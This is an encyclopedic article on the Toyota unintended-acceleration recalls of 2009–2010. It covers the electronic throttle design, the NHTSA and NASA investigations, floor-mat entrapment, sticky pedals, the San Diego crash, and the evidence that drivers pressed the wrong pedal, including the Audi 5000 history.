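# Toyota unintended acceleration: the engineering evidence, the US penalties and the dispute over the cause

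## The recalls of 2009 and 2010 and how the electronic throttle worked

Between October 2009 and January 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars in the United States after drivers reported unintended acceleration. Some investigators blamed accelerator pedals that could get trapped by a floor mat or stick because of internal friction. Others thought that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Still others suspected the electronics that had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. NASA engineers looked for an electronic fault and reported in 2011 that they had found none likely to explain the large surges. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota after hearing expert testimony about its software.

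Toyota paid civil fines in 2010 for recalling cars too late, and in March 2014 federal prosecutors charged it over misleading statements about two mechanical defects, trapped pedals and sticking pedals. Neither the fines nor the charge depended on whether these defects, driver error or a software fault caused most of the complaints.

### Unintended and sudden acceleration

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, defined *unintended acceleration* in its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) as "any degree of acceleration that the vehicle driver did not purposely cause". This broad definition covers an engine that idles unevenly, cruise control that behaves oddly on a hill, a car that leaps forward in a parking lot and a car that runs at full power down a highway for several miles.

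*Sudden acceleration* is a narrower term, which NHTSA took from Pollard and Sussman's 1989 government study, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*. It means a high-power surge from a standstill or a very low speed, with brakes that seem not to work. If a pedal catches under a mat at 70 miles an hour, the result is unintended acceleration but not sudden acceleration. If a car shoots out of a parking space while the driver believes the brake is doing nothing, it is both. News reports in 2010 often failed to distinguish these cases, as a committee of outside experts complained in the Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). This made it harder for readers to see that a good explanation of one might not explain the other well.

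Three terms describe causes of unintended acceleration. *Pedal entrapment* means that a floor mat or another object holds down an accelerator that the driver has pressed. A *sticky pedal* returns slowly, or stays partly pressed, because of friction inside its mechanism. *Pedal misapplication* means pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, or pressing both.

### From the pedal to the throttle

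The power of a gasoline engine depends mostly on how much air it takes in. The throttle, a plate that pivots inside the intake, controls that amount. In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, so the driver's foot opened it directly. In an electronic throttle control system, sensors on the pedal, a computer and a small motor replace the cable. Toyota calls its version ETCS-i. Some of its models had the system in the late 1990s, and the Camry, its mid-size sedan, got it in model year 2002.

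NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) gives the most detailed public description of how the system worked, chiefly in the 2005 Camry. Two sensors at the pedal each produced a voltage that rose as the driver pressed down. Both voltages rose at the same rate, with the second starting 0.8 volts higher. A broken wire, a sensor stuck at its highest value or a short circuit that made the two signals equal changed that gap, so the system could detect the fault.

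The voltages go to the engine control module, the computer that runs the engine. It contains two processors. The main processor compares the two pedal voltages, works out how far down the pedal is and converts that into a target angle for the throttle. Other functions can also ask for throttle, but only within limits:

| Function | How far it could open the throttle (2005 Camry) |
|---|---|
| Accelerator pedal | The full range, 0 to 84 degrees |
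| Idle speed control | Up to 15 degrees above its resting position, usually far less |
| Cruise control | As far as needed for a gentle acceleration of 0.06 g |
| Gear shifting | Up to 5 degrees, counted within the idle limit |
| Stability control | Could only close it |

Given these limits, an electronic fault could open the throttle fully only by producing signals that look like a pressed pedal or by disrupting the main processor.

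Once the main processor has a target angle, the module sends pulses of current to an electric motor, which turns the throttle through gears against two return springs. More current opens the throttle wider. Two more sensors measure the throttle's actual angle, and the processor keeps adjusting the current until it matches the target. If the motor loses power, the springs return the throttle to 6.5 degrees from fully closed, which is 3 or 4 degrees more open than at normal idle and just enough to keep the engine running.

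The module also meters the fuel and times the spark. NASA's engineers set these aside early on as causes of a surge, because extra fuel or an altered spark adds little power without more air. But the module can use fuel and spark to limit the engine's power when the throttle is too far open.

The second processor monitors the first. The two exchange regular signals, and the motor has power only while both are working normally, so either can shut it off. However, the second processor does not repeat the main processor's calculations and compare the answers. It can catch a main processor that has stopped or is sending inconsistent data. One of the central questions in the dispute over the software was whether it would also catch one that kept running but commanded the wrong throttle angle.

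### The fail-safe modes

When the module detects a fault, it stores a trouble code that a mechanic can read later and normally lights a warning lamp on the dashboard. It then puts the engine into a fail-safe mode, which limits its power. NASA counted five of these modes, two of which deal with the accelerator pedal.

The first is limp-home mode. It starts when one of the two pedal sensors fails, or when their voltages do not fit together. The module then relies on the sensor that still works and limits the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle, or as little as 10 on some engines, which lets the driver reach the side of the road or a garage at reduced speed. In this mode pressing the brake also closes the throttle. (NASA's tests turned up one particular fault in the pedal sensors that could defeat the limit.)

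Idle-only mode starts when the module cannot get a reliable signal from either pedal sensor. The engine then idles however far the driver presses the accelerator, so the car can only creep along. Power assistance for the brakes and steering keeps working.

The remaining modes cover faults further along the chain. If the throttle's sensors or motor fail, the module cuts the motor's power and springs set the throttle's position. If a processor fails, or the throttle sticks with too much air flowing through it, the engine stops. The fifth mode, a fuel cut, works during ordinary driving without any fault code. Whenever at least one pedal sensor indicates a released pedal and the engine is turning faster than 2,500 revolutions a minute, the module cuts off the fuel until the engine slows to about 1,100.

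The graded modes are a compromise, because stopping the engine at every fault would reduce one risk but create another in fast traffic. None of the modes can respond to a fault that the module does not detect. The fuel cut needs at least one sensor that indicates a released pedal. Two faults that together imitated a pressed pedal would trigger none of the five modes and leave no fault code.

Toyota changed the Camry's pedal sensors during the years in dispute. Through model year 2006 the pedal used potentiometers, in which a metal arm slides along a strip of electrical resistance. From model year 2007 it used Hall-effect sensors, in which a magnetic part moves around a chip without touching it. The newer type has no sliding contact to wear out, and its stronger signal is less easily disturbed by stray electrical paths. The two types fail in different ways, so a fault in the pedal of a 2005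 Camry is weak evidence about a 2007 model. Toyota had made the same change to the throttle sensors in model year 2004.

### What NHTSA has to prove

American law requires a manufacturer to recall its vehicles when it learns that they have a safety-related defect. If NHTSA believes that a recall is necessary and the company refuses, the agency can order one and ask a federal court to enforce the order. According to NHTSA, the agency would have to prove in court that the defect has caused, or is likely to cause, a substantial number of failures when consumers use the vehicle, and that these failures pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

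To meet the test, the agency needs evidence that a failure occurs, or probably will, in cars that people drive. An engineer who makes a throttle open in a laboratory by wiring in a fault has shown only that the failure is possible. The same expert committee noted in the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* that NHTSA does not consider it part of its mission to search a maker's electronics for every way they might fail. It looks for defects that present a demonstrable hazard. This makes sense for an agency that has to defend its orders in court, but it also means that a finding of no defect does not show that the electronics are sound.

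NHTSA may seek a recall even when users contribute to the problem. In 2007 it asked Toyota to recall floor mats, although the trouble arose when people stacked them on top of other mats or left them unhooked.

Most of NHTSA's information comes from drivers, who file 30,000 to 40,000 complaints in an ordinary year. Its Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in these complaints. The office usually finishes a preliminary evaluation within 120 days, and may then begin a longer engineering analysis. The public can also petition for an investigation. Few cases reach an order, because manufacturers nearly always recall cars voluntarily, and they start most recalls before NHTSA has opened an investigation. Timing mattered most for Toyota, because a company that has known of a defect for months can break the law by recalling late, even if it recalls every affected car.

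### Eight investigations before the large recalls

From 2003 to 2009, NHTSA opened eight actions on unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles, including those of its luxury brand, Lexus. Two of the actions led to recalls.

| Opened | Vehicles (model years) | Who started it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Lexus GS and LS (1997–2000) | Owner's petition | Denied |
| 2004 | Camry, Lexus ES 300 (2002–2003) | Petition and NHTSA's own screening | Investigated, closed without a recall |
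| 2005 | Camry, Lexus ES 300 and ES 330 (2002–2005) | Petition | Denied |
| 2006 | Camry, Solara (2002–2006) | Petition | Denied |
| 2007 | Camry, Lexus ES 350 (2007–2008) | NHTSA | Recall of floor mats |
| 2008 | Sienna minivan (2004) | NHTSA | Recall of a trim panel |
| 2008 | Tacoma pickup (2006–2007) | Petition | Denied |
| 2009 | Lexus ES 300 (2002–2003), ES 350 (2007) | Petition | Denied because a new recall covered the problem |

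Every vehicle in the table except the Sienna had the electronic throttle, and several petitioners named it as the likely cause. NHTSA examined this possibility most closely in its 2004 investigation. One of its engineers had found 38 Camry complaints that might involve the electronic throttle, and the owner of a Lexus ES 300 that had crashed in a parking lot submitted 37 more. Investigators interviewed drivers, inspected cars and met Toyota's engineers. Many drivers described pressing hard on the brake with no effect, which a throttle fault alone could not explain, and the inspections found no failed parts or stored fault codes. NHTSA closed the case in July 2004, four months after opening it. It also attributed the incidents in the other early cases to pedal misapplication. For the Tacoma, it found no evidence of a defect but could not identify a likely cause.

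In March 2007 NHTSA opened an investigation on only five complaints, from drivers of a car that had been on sale for a few months. The drivers said they had pressed the accelerator on purpose, to pass or join traffic, and the engine had stayed at full power after they lifted their foot. The common factor was a thick rubber all-weather mat, and in September 2007 Toyota recalled 55,000 of the mats. The Sienna case began with one complaint and one report from Toyota's field staff. A loose panel beside the driver's foot could catch the pedal if a mechanic had forgotten to refit a plastic pin.

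Both of the investigations that NHTSA started on its own ended in a recall, and none of the other six did. This is limited evidence about the cause, because a mat or a panel is still there for an inspector to examine, while some failures of electronics and software leave nothing behind, as the committee pointed out in the Transportation Research Board study. An inspection that looks for damaged parts and stored codes will therefore find trapped pedals more readily than passing electronic faults. A driver's foot on the wrong pedal also leaves no mark on the car, so a lack of physical evidence doesn't favor an electronic fault over driver error.

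### The recalls of 2009 and 2010

In August 2009 a Lexus ES 350 crashed near San Diego, killing four people, and NHTSA concluded that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. The agency decided that recalling mats and warning owners would not be enough and pressed Toyota to change the pedal. On October 5, 2009, Toyota gave official notice that it would recall 3.8 million vehicles. Dealers would reshape or replace the accelerators. At NHTSA's urging, Toyota also added brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, to recalled models with push-button ignition. It did not add the feature to recalled models with ordinary keys. On January 27, 2010, Toyota added 1.1 million vehicles to the recall.

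The sticky-pedal recall came in between, on January 21, 2010, and covered 2.3 million vehicles with accelerator pedals supplied by CTS Corporation of Indiana. Toyota contacted NHTSA about the defect that month and announced the recall two days after the agency told it to act promptly. At the end of January, Toyota extended the recall to about 1.8 million cars in Europe and 75,000 in China. In the United States, it announced both this recall and the entrapment recall before NHTSA opened a formal investigation of either problem, although the agency was preparing to.

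The three American figures add up to 7.2 million, which agrees with NHTSA's total of more than seven million vehicles in four months. That total counts many vehicles twice because they fell under both recalls and needed both repairs.

On February 16, 2010, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recalls covered every car with these defects and every cause in the vehicle that Toyota knew about. Its staff reviewed tens of thousands of company documents and reported finding no new potential cause. In February 2011, Toyota recalled another 2.17 million vehicles in the United States because their accelerators could catch on parts of the car's floor.

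### Congress and the two outside studies

In the four months after the January recalls, congressional committees held seven hearings on the recalls, unintended acceleration and NHTSA itself. Some witnesses said they believed an electronic defect was responsible. One of them, David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, described experiments in which he had made Toyotas accelerate by introducing faults. Others doubted that NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic defect or the staff to monitor the national fleet of cars. The Secretary of Transportation and the head of NHTSA promised more research, and in March 2010 the agency commissioned two studies.

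NHTSA asked NASA whether Toyota's throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether those weaknesses could realistically be expected to appear in consumers' use. The second half of the question closely follows the legal test for a defect. The NASA team had Toyota's drawings and software source code, as well as six cars that NHTSA had obtained from owners who had complained. It concentrated on the 2005 Camry because that model shared parts with both older and newer versions. NHTSA published the team's findings with its own in February 2011.

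NHTSA also commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars that advises the government. It asked the Academy to look beyond Toyota at how carmakers ensure the safety of their electronics and what NHTSA needed in order to oversee them. The Academy's research arm set up a committee of sixteen, which first met on June 30, 2010, and published *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* in 2012. The committee was not asked to investigate the causes of unintended acceleration itself, and it relied on NASA's and NHTSA's work for the Toyota electronics. Its report is therefore valuable as a review of the two agencies' reasoning, but it is not a second test of the throttle.

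## The case for trapped and sticking pedals

NHTSA thought the defects in Toyota's cars were mechanical, and NASA's study did not change its view. In its 2011 assessment, NHTSA named two defects, pedal entrapment and sticky pedals, and reported no other cause in the vehicles themselves. It attributed most of the complaints to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. It blamed the two defects for a smaller group, including the long runs at high speed that it considered the most dangerous.

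Toyota was slow to accept this. Soon after the San Diego crash, it pointed out that a floor mat could interfere with the accelerator in any make of car. When it gave notice of the October 2009 recall, it asked NHTSA to state on the agency's website that Toyota had not decided that the cars had a safety-related defect. But in September 2009 a manager had already told executives that there were three confirmed types of unintended acceleration in North America, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota accepted in a 2014 deal with prosecutors: floor mats that interfered with the pedal, pedals that stuck or returned slowly, and customers who pressed both pedals at once.

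### How a floor mat holds down the pedal

In 2007 Toyota recalled an accessory rubber all-weather floor mat. Two hooks on the floor hold the mat in place, though one is enough. If it comes off both, it can slide forward under the accelerator. Gentle driving may cause no trouble, but a pedal pressed all the way to the floor can catch in one of the mat's grooves and stay there when the driver lifts their foot. A NHTSA laboratory examined this fault in a 2007 Lexus ES 350, and its memo accompanies NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007), the closing summary of the agency's investigation.

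The pedal could not give way because it was a single rigid piece. Investigators who inspected the San Diego wreck noted that its lever had no hinge beyond the main pivot and "no means for relieving forces caused by interferences", according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The sensors correctly registered a fully pressed pedal, so there was no fault for the engine control module to detect and nothing to trigger a fail-safe mode.

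Owners gave several reasons for loose mats, most often that the car had come from the dealer that way. A rubber mat stacked on a carpet one could not reach the hooks, and few owners had noticed the warning about this on the mat. A car with a stuck pedal was hard to stop. Pumping the brakes used up their power assistance. The button that replaced the ignition key stopped a moving car's engine only if the driver held it for three seconds, and the owner's manual did not mention this. Many owners also had trouble finding neutral in the shift lever's zigzag pattern.

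The laboratory also sent a survey to 1,986 owners of the 2007 ES 350. Of the 600 who replied, 59 reported unintended acceleration, and 35 of those had the rubber mats. The memo's summary counts all 35 as complaints about the mat, but its main text says only that "several" of these owners described a pedal caught in a groove. Owners who had experienced unintended acceleration were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore good evidence that entrapment was happening to ordinary drivers, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

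### Clearance and Toyota's mat tests

Whether a loose mat can trap the pedal depends partly on the gap between the floor and the fully pressed pedal. A mat can lie beneath a pedal whose tip stops well above the floor, but a tip that reaches the floor has to push into or past any mat in its way, and the mat can then hold it there.

After the 2007 mat recall, Toyota's engineers adopted a minimum gap of 10 millimeters and a rule that new models must resist entrapment in tests with unsecured mats. But the company applied these rules only when it fully redesigned a model, every three to five years. The car that crashed near San Diego did not meet the guideline, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*.

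In the fall of 2009 Toyota measured the pedal clearance in its existing models. One internal document included the note "10 [millimeters] or less is high risk". Seven of the eight models in the October recall fell into that range. The Corolla and the Venza, which Toyota had not recalled, had a clearance of 0 millimeters.

Engineers at Toyota's California office also unhooked the all-weather mat made for each model, moved it forward by hand in small steps and checked whether the pedal caught. It did in seven of the eight recalled models. The exception was the Prius, but its mat was a version that Toyota had redesigned in 2006 to make entrapment less likely, so the result does not show whether the car or the mat made the difference.

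The engineers also noticed that the floor under the accelerator was concave in the Corolla, the Camry, the Avalon and two Lexus models, so a mat could bend into the hollow and stay there. NHTSA found a similar hollow in its own Camrys. From model year 2007, Toyota had put foam padding under the carpet at the front of the driver's footwell but not behind the accelerator, which left a cavity that the pedal could push a mat into.

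Moving a mat by hand shows that a loose mat can trap the pedal, but not how often mats work loose on the road. The match between the measurements and drivers' reports is better evidence, because NHTSA had picked the eight models mainly from complaints, without seeing Toyota's figures, and seven turned out to have little clearance. But small clearances may have been common across Toyota's range, which would weaken this evidence. In a November 2009 company memo, Toyota admitted that it had more models than its competitors in which the tip of the pedal served as the stop, and that its cars coped less well with badly fitted mats.

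In October one of the California engineers ranked the Corolla among the three worst models for entrapment, but Toyota did not pass this on to NHTSA. In January 2010 the agency told Toyota about new complaints that suggested entrapment in unrecalled models, including the Corolla, and Toyota added the Corolla, the Highlander and the Venza to the recall. Publicity may have prompted some of those complaints, but the tests had already identified the Corolla as vulnerable.

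Toyota was right that other makes could have the same problem. In 2008 NHTSA looked into WeatherTech mats, which another company sold for many brands of car. It knew of 12 complaints about 11 models from Ford, Hyundai and others. None involved a crash, and no combination of car and mat appeared twice. The investigation of Toyota's mat had counted 49 complaints and 10 crashes involving two models. NHTSA kept the number of WeatherTech mats confidential, so the public can't compare the complaint rates, but the Toyota complaints were far more concentrated.

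### The San Diego crash

On August 28, 2009, Mark Saylor, a California Highway Patrol officer, borrowed a 2009 Lexus ES 350 from a dealer near San Diego while his own Lexus was in for service. That evening the car ran out of control on a freeway with his wife, daughter and brother-in-law aboard. His brother-in-law called 911 and said that the accelerator was stuck and that they had no brakes. Where the freeway ended, the car hit another vehicle at well over 100 miles an hour, struck an embankment and burned. All four died. Most of the evidence is in the sheriff's report that Sergeant Hill (2009) sent to NHTSA.

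The driver's mat had a part number for the Lexus RX 400h, a sport utility vehicle. It was too long for the sedan and was not attached to either retaining clip. The accelerator had melted into its upper right corner. The brake pads had melted and bubbled, and the discs were discolored. Fire can cause the same damage, but the left front wheel had torn off on impact and escaped the flames, and a Highway Patrol specialist judged that long, hard braking had caused the damage. Saylor had therefore almost certainly not mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Two drivers had seen the car moving slowly with its hazard lights on before it passed them at high speed within about a minute. This would make sense if the brakes held the engine back until they overheated.

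None of this proves that the mat had trapped the pedal before the crash. The melted rubber shows that pedal and mat were touching during the fire, but investigators could not tell whether the impact had thrown the mat forward. The fire had damaged the event data recorder, and Toyota's technicians could not read it. The car was also too badly damaged to test for an electrical or software fault, and the sheriff's report recommended ruling these out. The Los Angeles Times' *Report inconclusive on floor mat’s role in fatal Toyota crash* emphasized the open questions.

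The same car had accelerated out of control with another customer, Frank Bernard, a few days earlier. He had sped up hard to get ahead of a truck on a freeway ramp, and when he lifted his foot the car kept going to 80 or 85 miles an hour. He braked steadily, pressed the stop button several times without effect, and finally got the car into neutral and stopped. He then saw the accelerator stuck under the mat, freed it with his foot, pulled the mat back and drove on without trouble. When he returned the car on August 25, three days before the crash, he told the receptionist he thought the mat was to blame. She first told investigators she had never had a complaint about a loaned car, but later remembered an older couple who had said the mat made the car go to full throttle.

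The deputies also tried the two mats in a new ES 350. The pedal cleared the mat made for that car every time. They then fitted the RX 400h mat, which the dealer's vice president had told them would not fit, and found that it lined up with the clips. Each time they pressed the pedal by hand, it caught on the edge of the mat and stayed caught.

Bernard's account is the strongest evidence, because he saw the trapped pedal and ended the surge by freeing it. If the electronics caused Saylor's crash, a second, unrelated fault must have produced the same effect in the same car within days. Two customers drove the car between Bernard and Saylor and noticed no problem, but neither went faster than about 65 miles an hour, and they may never have pressed the pedal to the floor.

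The sheriff's department agreed with NHTSA that the mat was the cause, as does Toyota's own company history, *Section 3. Recommitment to Quality*. Responsibility was still disputed. According to East County Magazine's *Saylor Case Against Lexus Dealership Settles*, the lawsuit accused the dealer of fitting oversized mats and ignoring Toyota's warnings. The dealer's lawyers blamed the small clearance under the pedal and the lack of brake override. Both sides could be right about the facts, since the crash probably required both the wrong mat and a pedal that came down far enough to catch on it.

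### Sticky pedals

The second defect was inside the pedal and did not involve floor mats. CTS supplied pedals with a friction lever, which gives the pedal some resistance as it moves. Under certain conditions, a plastic in the mechanism could cause too much friction and make the pedal stick. Some owners also found the pedal harder to press. The sensors correctly reported the stuck pedal's position, so the throttle stayed open by the same amount. NHTSA noted that sticking usually happened at lower power than entrapment. The car would keep accelerating when the driver eased off, but not normally at full throttle.

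European customers reported the problem first, in 2008 and early 2009. Some described "uncontrolled acceleration" and engines that raced to maximum speed. Even a partly open throttle can race an engine that is out of gear, though these descriptions sound more serious than that. Early in 2009 Toyota told its European distributors to replace sticking pedals with ones from another supplier. That spring it directed CTS to redesign the pedals for new European cars, replacing the plastic with a different material and changing the length of the friction lever.

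Toyota planned the same change for the United States, then canceled it in October 2009 to keep the problem from NHTSA. Its engineers had already reproduced the fault on September 17 in a pedal from an American car, after reports that summer involving a Matrix in Arizona and a Camry. An employee had also listed 39 warranty cases that he thought might have the same cause.

### How many crashes the two defects explain

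NHTSA could connect very few crashes to either defect. By the end of 2010 it had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents in Toyotas since 2000, and it traced only one of them, the San Diego crash, to the vehicle. It also traced to the vehicle a fatal crash that nobody had reported through its complaint system. In July 2007 a Camry had traveled about eight miles on a California interstate at more than 100 miles an hour before it hit two other vehicles, killing a person in one of them. Pedal entrapment caused both crashes. The agency traced no deaths to a sticky pedal.

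NHTSA could establish two cases, and the true number may be higher. Some relatives wrote years after the event, and in most cases the agency found no substantial evidence for or against unintended acceleration. But there is little reason to think trapped pedals explain many of the rest, because only 21 of the 75 reports specifically alleged unintended acceleration. After the October 2009 recall, NHTSA received two more claims of entrapment in fatal crashes. It found no sign of entrapment in the police reports, and the police had cited both drivers for impaired driving.

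NHTSA's field inspections in 2010 gave a similar result. The agency examined 58 recent crashes and found one trapped pedal, in a car whose driver had been passing on a highway. The event data recorder showed a high, constant accelerator signal while the brake lights stayed on, as expected with a trapped pedal. NHTSA attributed 39 of the other crashes to pedal misapplication. The remaining 18 had no usable recorder data or did not involve unintended acceleration.

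Entrapment also requires the driver to have just pressed the accelerator hard, but most complaints described a surge from a standstill or at parking speed. The 2002–2006 Camry had the highest rates of complaints and crashes, mostly of this kind, and Toyota did not include it in the entrapment recall. In the next Camry, which had the cavity behind the pedal, surges after a hard press and release were the second most common type. Mats therefore explain some of the complaints and crashes involving the newer car but very few of those involving the older one, which NASA studied most closely.

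Critics of Toyota think floor mats explain only part of the problem. Safety Research & Strategies' *Are Floor Mats the Cause of Sudden Unintended Acceleration in Toyotas?* (2014) accepts that mats probably caused some incidents but do not explain many others. NHTSA would agree, and the dispute is over whether drivers or electronics caused the rest.

Even where a mat is a plausible cause, the evidence can be weak. Jeffrey Pepski, a Minnesota owner, petitioned NHTSA after his 2007 ES 350 accelerated from 60 to 80 miles an hour and he could not lift the pedal with his foot. Toyota inspected the car, found nothing wrong and blamed an out-of-position mat. Pepski disputed this, and NHTSA denied his petition. A pedal that will not lift suggests an obstruction, but finding no fault in the car does not establish where the mat was at the time.

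The link between sticky pedals and drivers' complaints is even weaker. Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles over the defect, but NHTSA had identified only one owner's complaint that it believed involved a sticky pedal, though it thought there might be others. Owners with a slow pedal may have gone to a dealer instead, as Toyota's warranty cases suggest. A pedal that does not return is dangerous, which justified the recall, but the defect does little to explain the crashes.

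### The remedies

Toyota's first remedy, in 2007, was a new mat that was much less likely to trap the pedal, even when loose. It was cheap and addressed the known cause. But Toyota could not tell which cars had the old mats, so it had to write to about 750,000 owners and rely on them to respond. The new mat also could not protect drivers whose cars had mats from another model, as the San Diego crash showed. In a September 2009 consumer alert, NHTSA (2009) told owners of the affected models to immediately remove any driver's-side mat.

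Under the October 2009 recall, dealers also shortened the accelerator pedal to increase its clearance, reshaped the floor beneath it on some models and replaced the old mats. Redesigned pedals became available from April 2010. Changing the pedal makes entrapment less likely whichever mat is in the car and whether or not the mat is hooked down. For the sticky pedals, CTS produced a new design with less friction, and dealers altered the existing pedals in the meantime.

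Brake override cuts the engine's power once the driver brakes, even if the accelerator pedal is still stuck. A Toyota spokesman had mentioned it as a possible fix in the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*. NHTSA tested it on five Camrys from model years 2007 to 2009 and found that it shortened their stopping distances at full throttle. NASA's engineers thought it could protect a driver whether the cause was mechanical, electronic or in the software. Saylor was braking hard, the situation brake override is meant for, but the ES 350 he had borrowed did not have it. It does not help a driver who presses only the accelerator, mistaking it for the brake.

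## The case for drivers pressing the wrong pedal

Trapped and sticking pedals account for few of the surges that began in parking spaces and driveways. In its 2011 assessment, NHTSA called pedal misapplication the most likely cause of these surges when drivers reported that the brakes had no effect or that the surge began as they braked.

Richard Schmidt, a psychologist at UCLA who studied how people control their movements, went further, telling the Los Angeles Times that drivers who say they had a foot on the brake are "just plain wrong", in a passage reprinted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Psychology behind denying driver error with sudden acceleration*. Schmidt and Young (2010) suggested in *Cars gone wild* that essentially all of the then-recent reports might be cases of pedal error. The writer Malcolm Gladwell took up Schmidt's view in a 2016 podcast. According to the hostile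 summary in Safety Research & Strategies' *A Tipping Point*, he argued that brakes always overcome the throttle and that people who blame the electronics are deluded.

Much of the case for pedal error depends on the brakes. If a car shoots across a parking lot while the driver presses hard on the brake, the brakes must have failed at the same moment as the throttle, then recovered before anyone inspected them. Pressing the accelerator by mistake explains both the surge and why the brakes seemed not to work.

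### The Audi 5000 affair

This dispute is older than Toyota's electronic throttle. In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000, a German luxury sedan, reported that it leapt forward or backward when they shifted out of Park. The reports eventually included some 700 accidents and six deaths. In November 1986 the CBS program *60 Minutes* interviewed six people who had sued Audi and showed one of the cars surging. The broadcast did not disclose that a plaintiff's expert witness had drilled into the car's transmission and connected a canister of compressed air. Audi's US sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991.

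Audi blamed its customers, but it also adjusted the distance between the pedals and later fitted a shift lock, which keeps the lever in Park until the driver presses the brake.

Audi had an unusually high rate of complaints, but NHTSA had thousands of reports covering almost every make. Over 15 years it had opened more than 100 investigations into more than 20 manufacturers and treated each one separately. In October 1987 its administrator ordered an independent review of the whole subject. The Transportation Systems Center, a government research laboratory, carried it out with a panel of eight outside experts, among them an MIT engine specialist and a garage mechanic. Pollard and Sussman (1989) reported the results in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, nicknamed the Silver Book.

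### How the Silver Book reached its conclusion

Pollard and Sussman focused on ten cars, including two Audi 5000s and a Toyota Cressida. They obtained circuit diagrams and source code from the manufacturers and interviewed about 20 owners. NHTSA's test center simulated faults in the same or similar models.

The argument for pedal error was by elimination. A full-power surge needs a wide-open throttle, and in the cars of the time only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open it that far. A frayed cable or a badly fitted part could hold it open afterward, but an inspector could normally find the fault.

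The cruise control remained a possible cause, so the researchers ran Audi units for several months in a chamber at temperatures from 0 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, while varying the supply voltage and exposing the units to electrical interference and a CB radio transmitter. Interference occasionally switched on the pump that pulls the throttle open, but never for more than half a second. Engineers at the test center applied hundreds of sparks of up to 25,000 volts to each car, and no throttle opened. They also simulated the worst cruise-control failure they could devise and braked two seconds later. With at least 60 pounds of force on the brake pedal, all but one of the cars stopped in about 30 feet or less.

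The researchers also found no relevant way for brakes to fail and then repair themselves. They wrote that where there was no sign of a sticking throttle or a cruise-control fault, the "inescapable conclusion" was that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both pedals together.

The complaints also supported the pedal-error explanation. Almost none involved a manual transmission, although most of the other engine parts were the same or similar. A driver with a clutch has to place both feet carefully to get the car moving. Complaints also fell steeply as the cars' mileage rose, as one would expect if drivers were getting used to the pedals. An early defect that dealers then repaired could produce the same decline, so the mileage pattern is weaker evidence than the transmission pattern.

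The shift lock, which forces drivers to brake, allowed a comparison closer to an experiment. Between September 1986 and November 1988, Audis with the lock had a complaint rate about 60 percent lower than Audis without it. Schmidt and Young regard this as a crucial test that rejects a vehicle defect. The result is strong evidence against the drivers' claims that they were braking. The lock makes no difference to people who are already braking, so many of the drivers must have had their foot somewhere else. But the result is weaker evidence about what started the car moving, because a driver whose foot is already on the brake can also keep a real engine surge from causing a crash.

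### Why a driver presses the wrong pedal and keeps pressing

In a 1989 review, Schmidt attributed surges at start-up to badly executed movements rather than wrong choices. The driver decides to brake and the leg begins the right movement, but small random variations in the muscles and spinal cord send the foot off course. Schmidt's essay *Braking Bad* (2010) compares this to a basketball player who makes 90 percent of free throws and still sometimes misses. Someone who has just got into the car may be sitting slightly askew, which makes a miss more likely. The accidents in the review often involved drivers with less experience of that particular car, according to *The Farmers Market*, a textbook excerpt from Human Kinetics.

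Because the driver meant to press the brake, nothing seems wrong until the car moves. The natural response is to press harder on what they think is the brake, which opens the throttle further. The driver panics and has only seconds to work out what is happening, although Schmidt's review described episodes lasting up to 12 seconds. Panicked drivers rarely switch off the ignition or shift to neutral. NHTSA's worst example is a 2003 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a car traveled 750 feet, killing 10 people and injuring 63.

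Pollard and Sussman gave several reasons why a sober, honest driver might still insist that the brakes had failed. In some cars, pressing both pedals with one foot feels much like pressing the brake alone. An overloaded driver may stop noticing what their foot does and remember only what they meant it to do. A few drivers had head injuries that erased their memory of the accident, and they may have assumed that they braked as usual. Others may have unconsciously changed the memory to protect their self-respect. In a small proportion of cases, the throttle really had stuck, and the driver mistook the longer stopping distance for brake failure.

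These were hypotheses from psychologists, and nobody had tested them on the drivers in the complaints. But three experiments tested whether a startled driver might hit the wrong pedal:

| Experiment | People tested | What the experimenter triggered | Pedal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's test center, 1986 Audi 5000 | 32 | Engine idling at its highest speed | 1 |
| John Tomerlin for *Road & Track*, three cars | 130 | High idle speed | 2 |
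| Tomerlin, 1988 | 169 | Wide-open throttle | 1 |

The driver in the Audi lost control so badly that the experimenter switched off the engine. Four errors among 331 people is a little over one percent. The rate on the road could be higher or lower, because people in an experiment may be more alert than usual and nobody knows how often cars startled their drivers in ordinary use.

Pollard and Sussman found that an electronic defect in some Audi 5000s caused a high idle, which could push the car forward at up to 0.3 g for less than two seconds. That is well short of full power but enough to startle a driver. The Silver Book's explanation therefore allows for a minor malfunction that becomes dangerous when the driver responds by pressing the wrong pedal.

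### Pedal errors in police reports

North Carolina has the best records of pedal errors, because its police write a searchable description of each crash and, unlike most states' police, also report crashes in parking lots. Schmidt and Young searched more than a million reports from 1979 to 1995 for words such as "pedal" and "slipped", then read about 20,000 of them. They found 3,740 crashes clearly caused by pedal errors, which the drivers themselves had generally reported. In about three-quarters of these crashes the driver's foot slipped off the brake, and in the rest it went straight to the wrong pedal. More than four-fifths happened in unhurried conditions.

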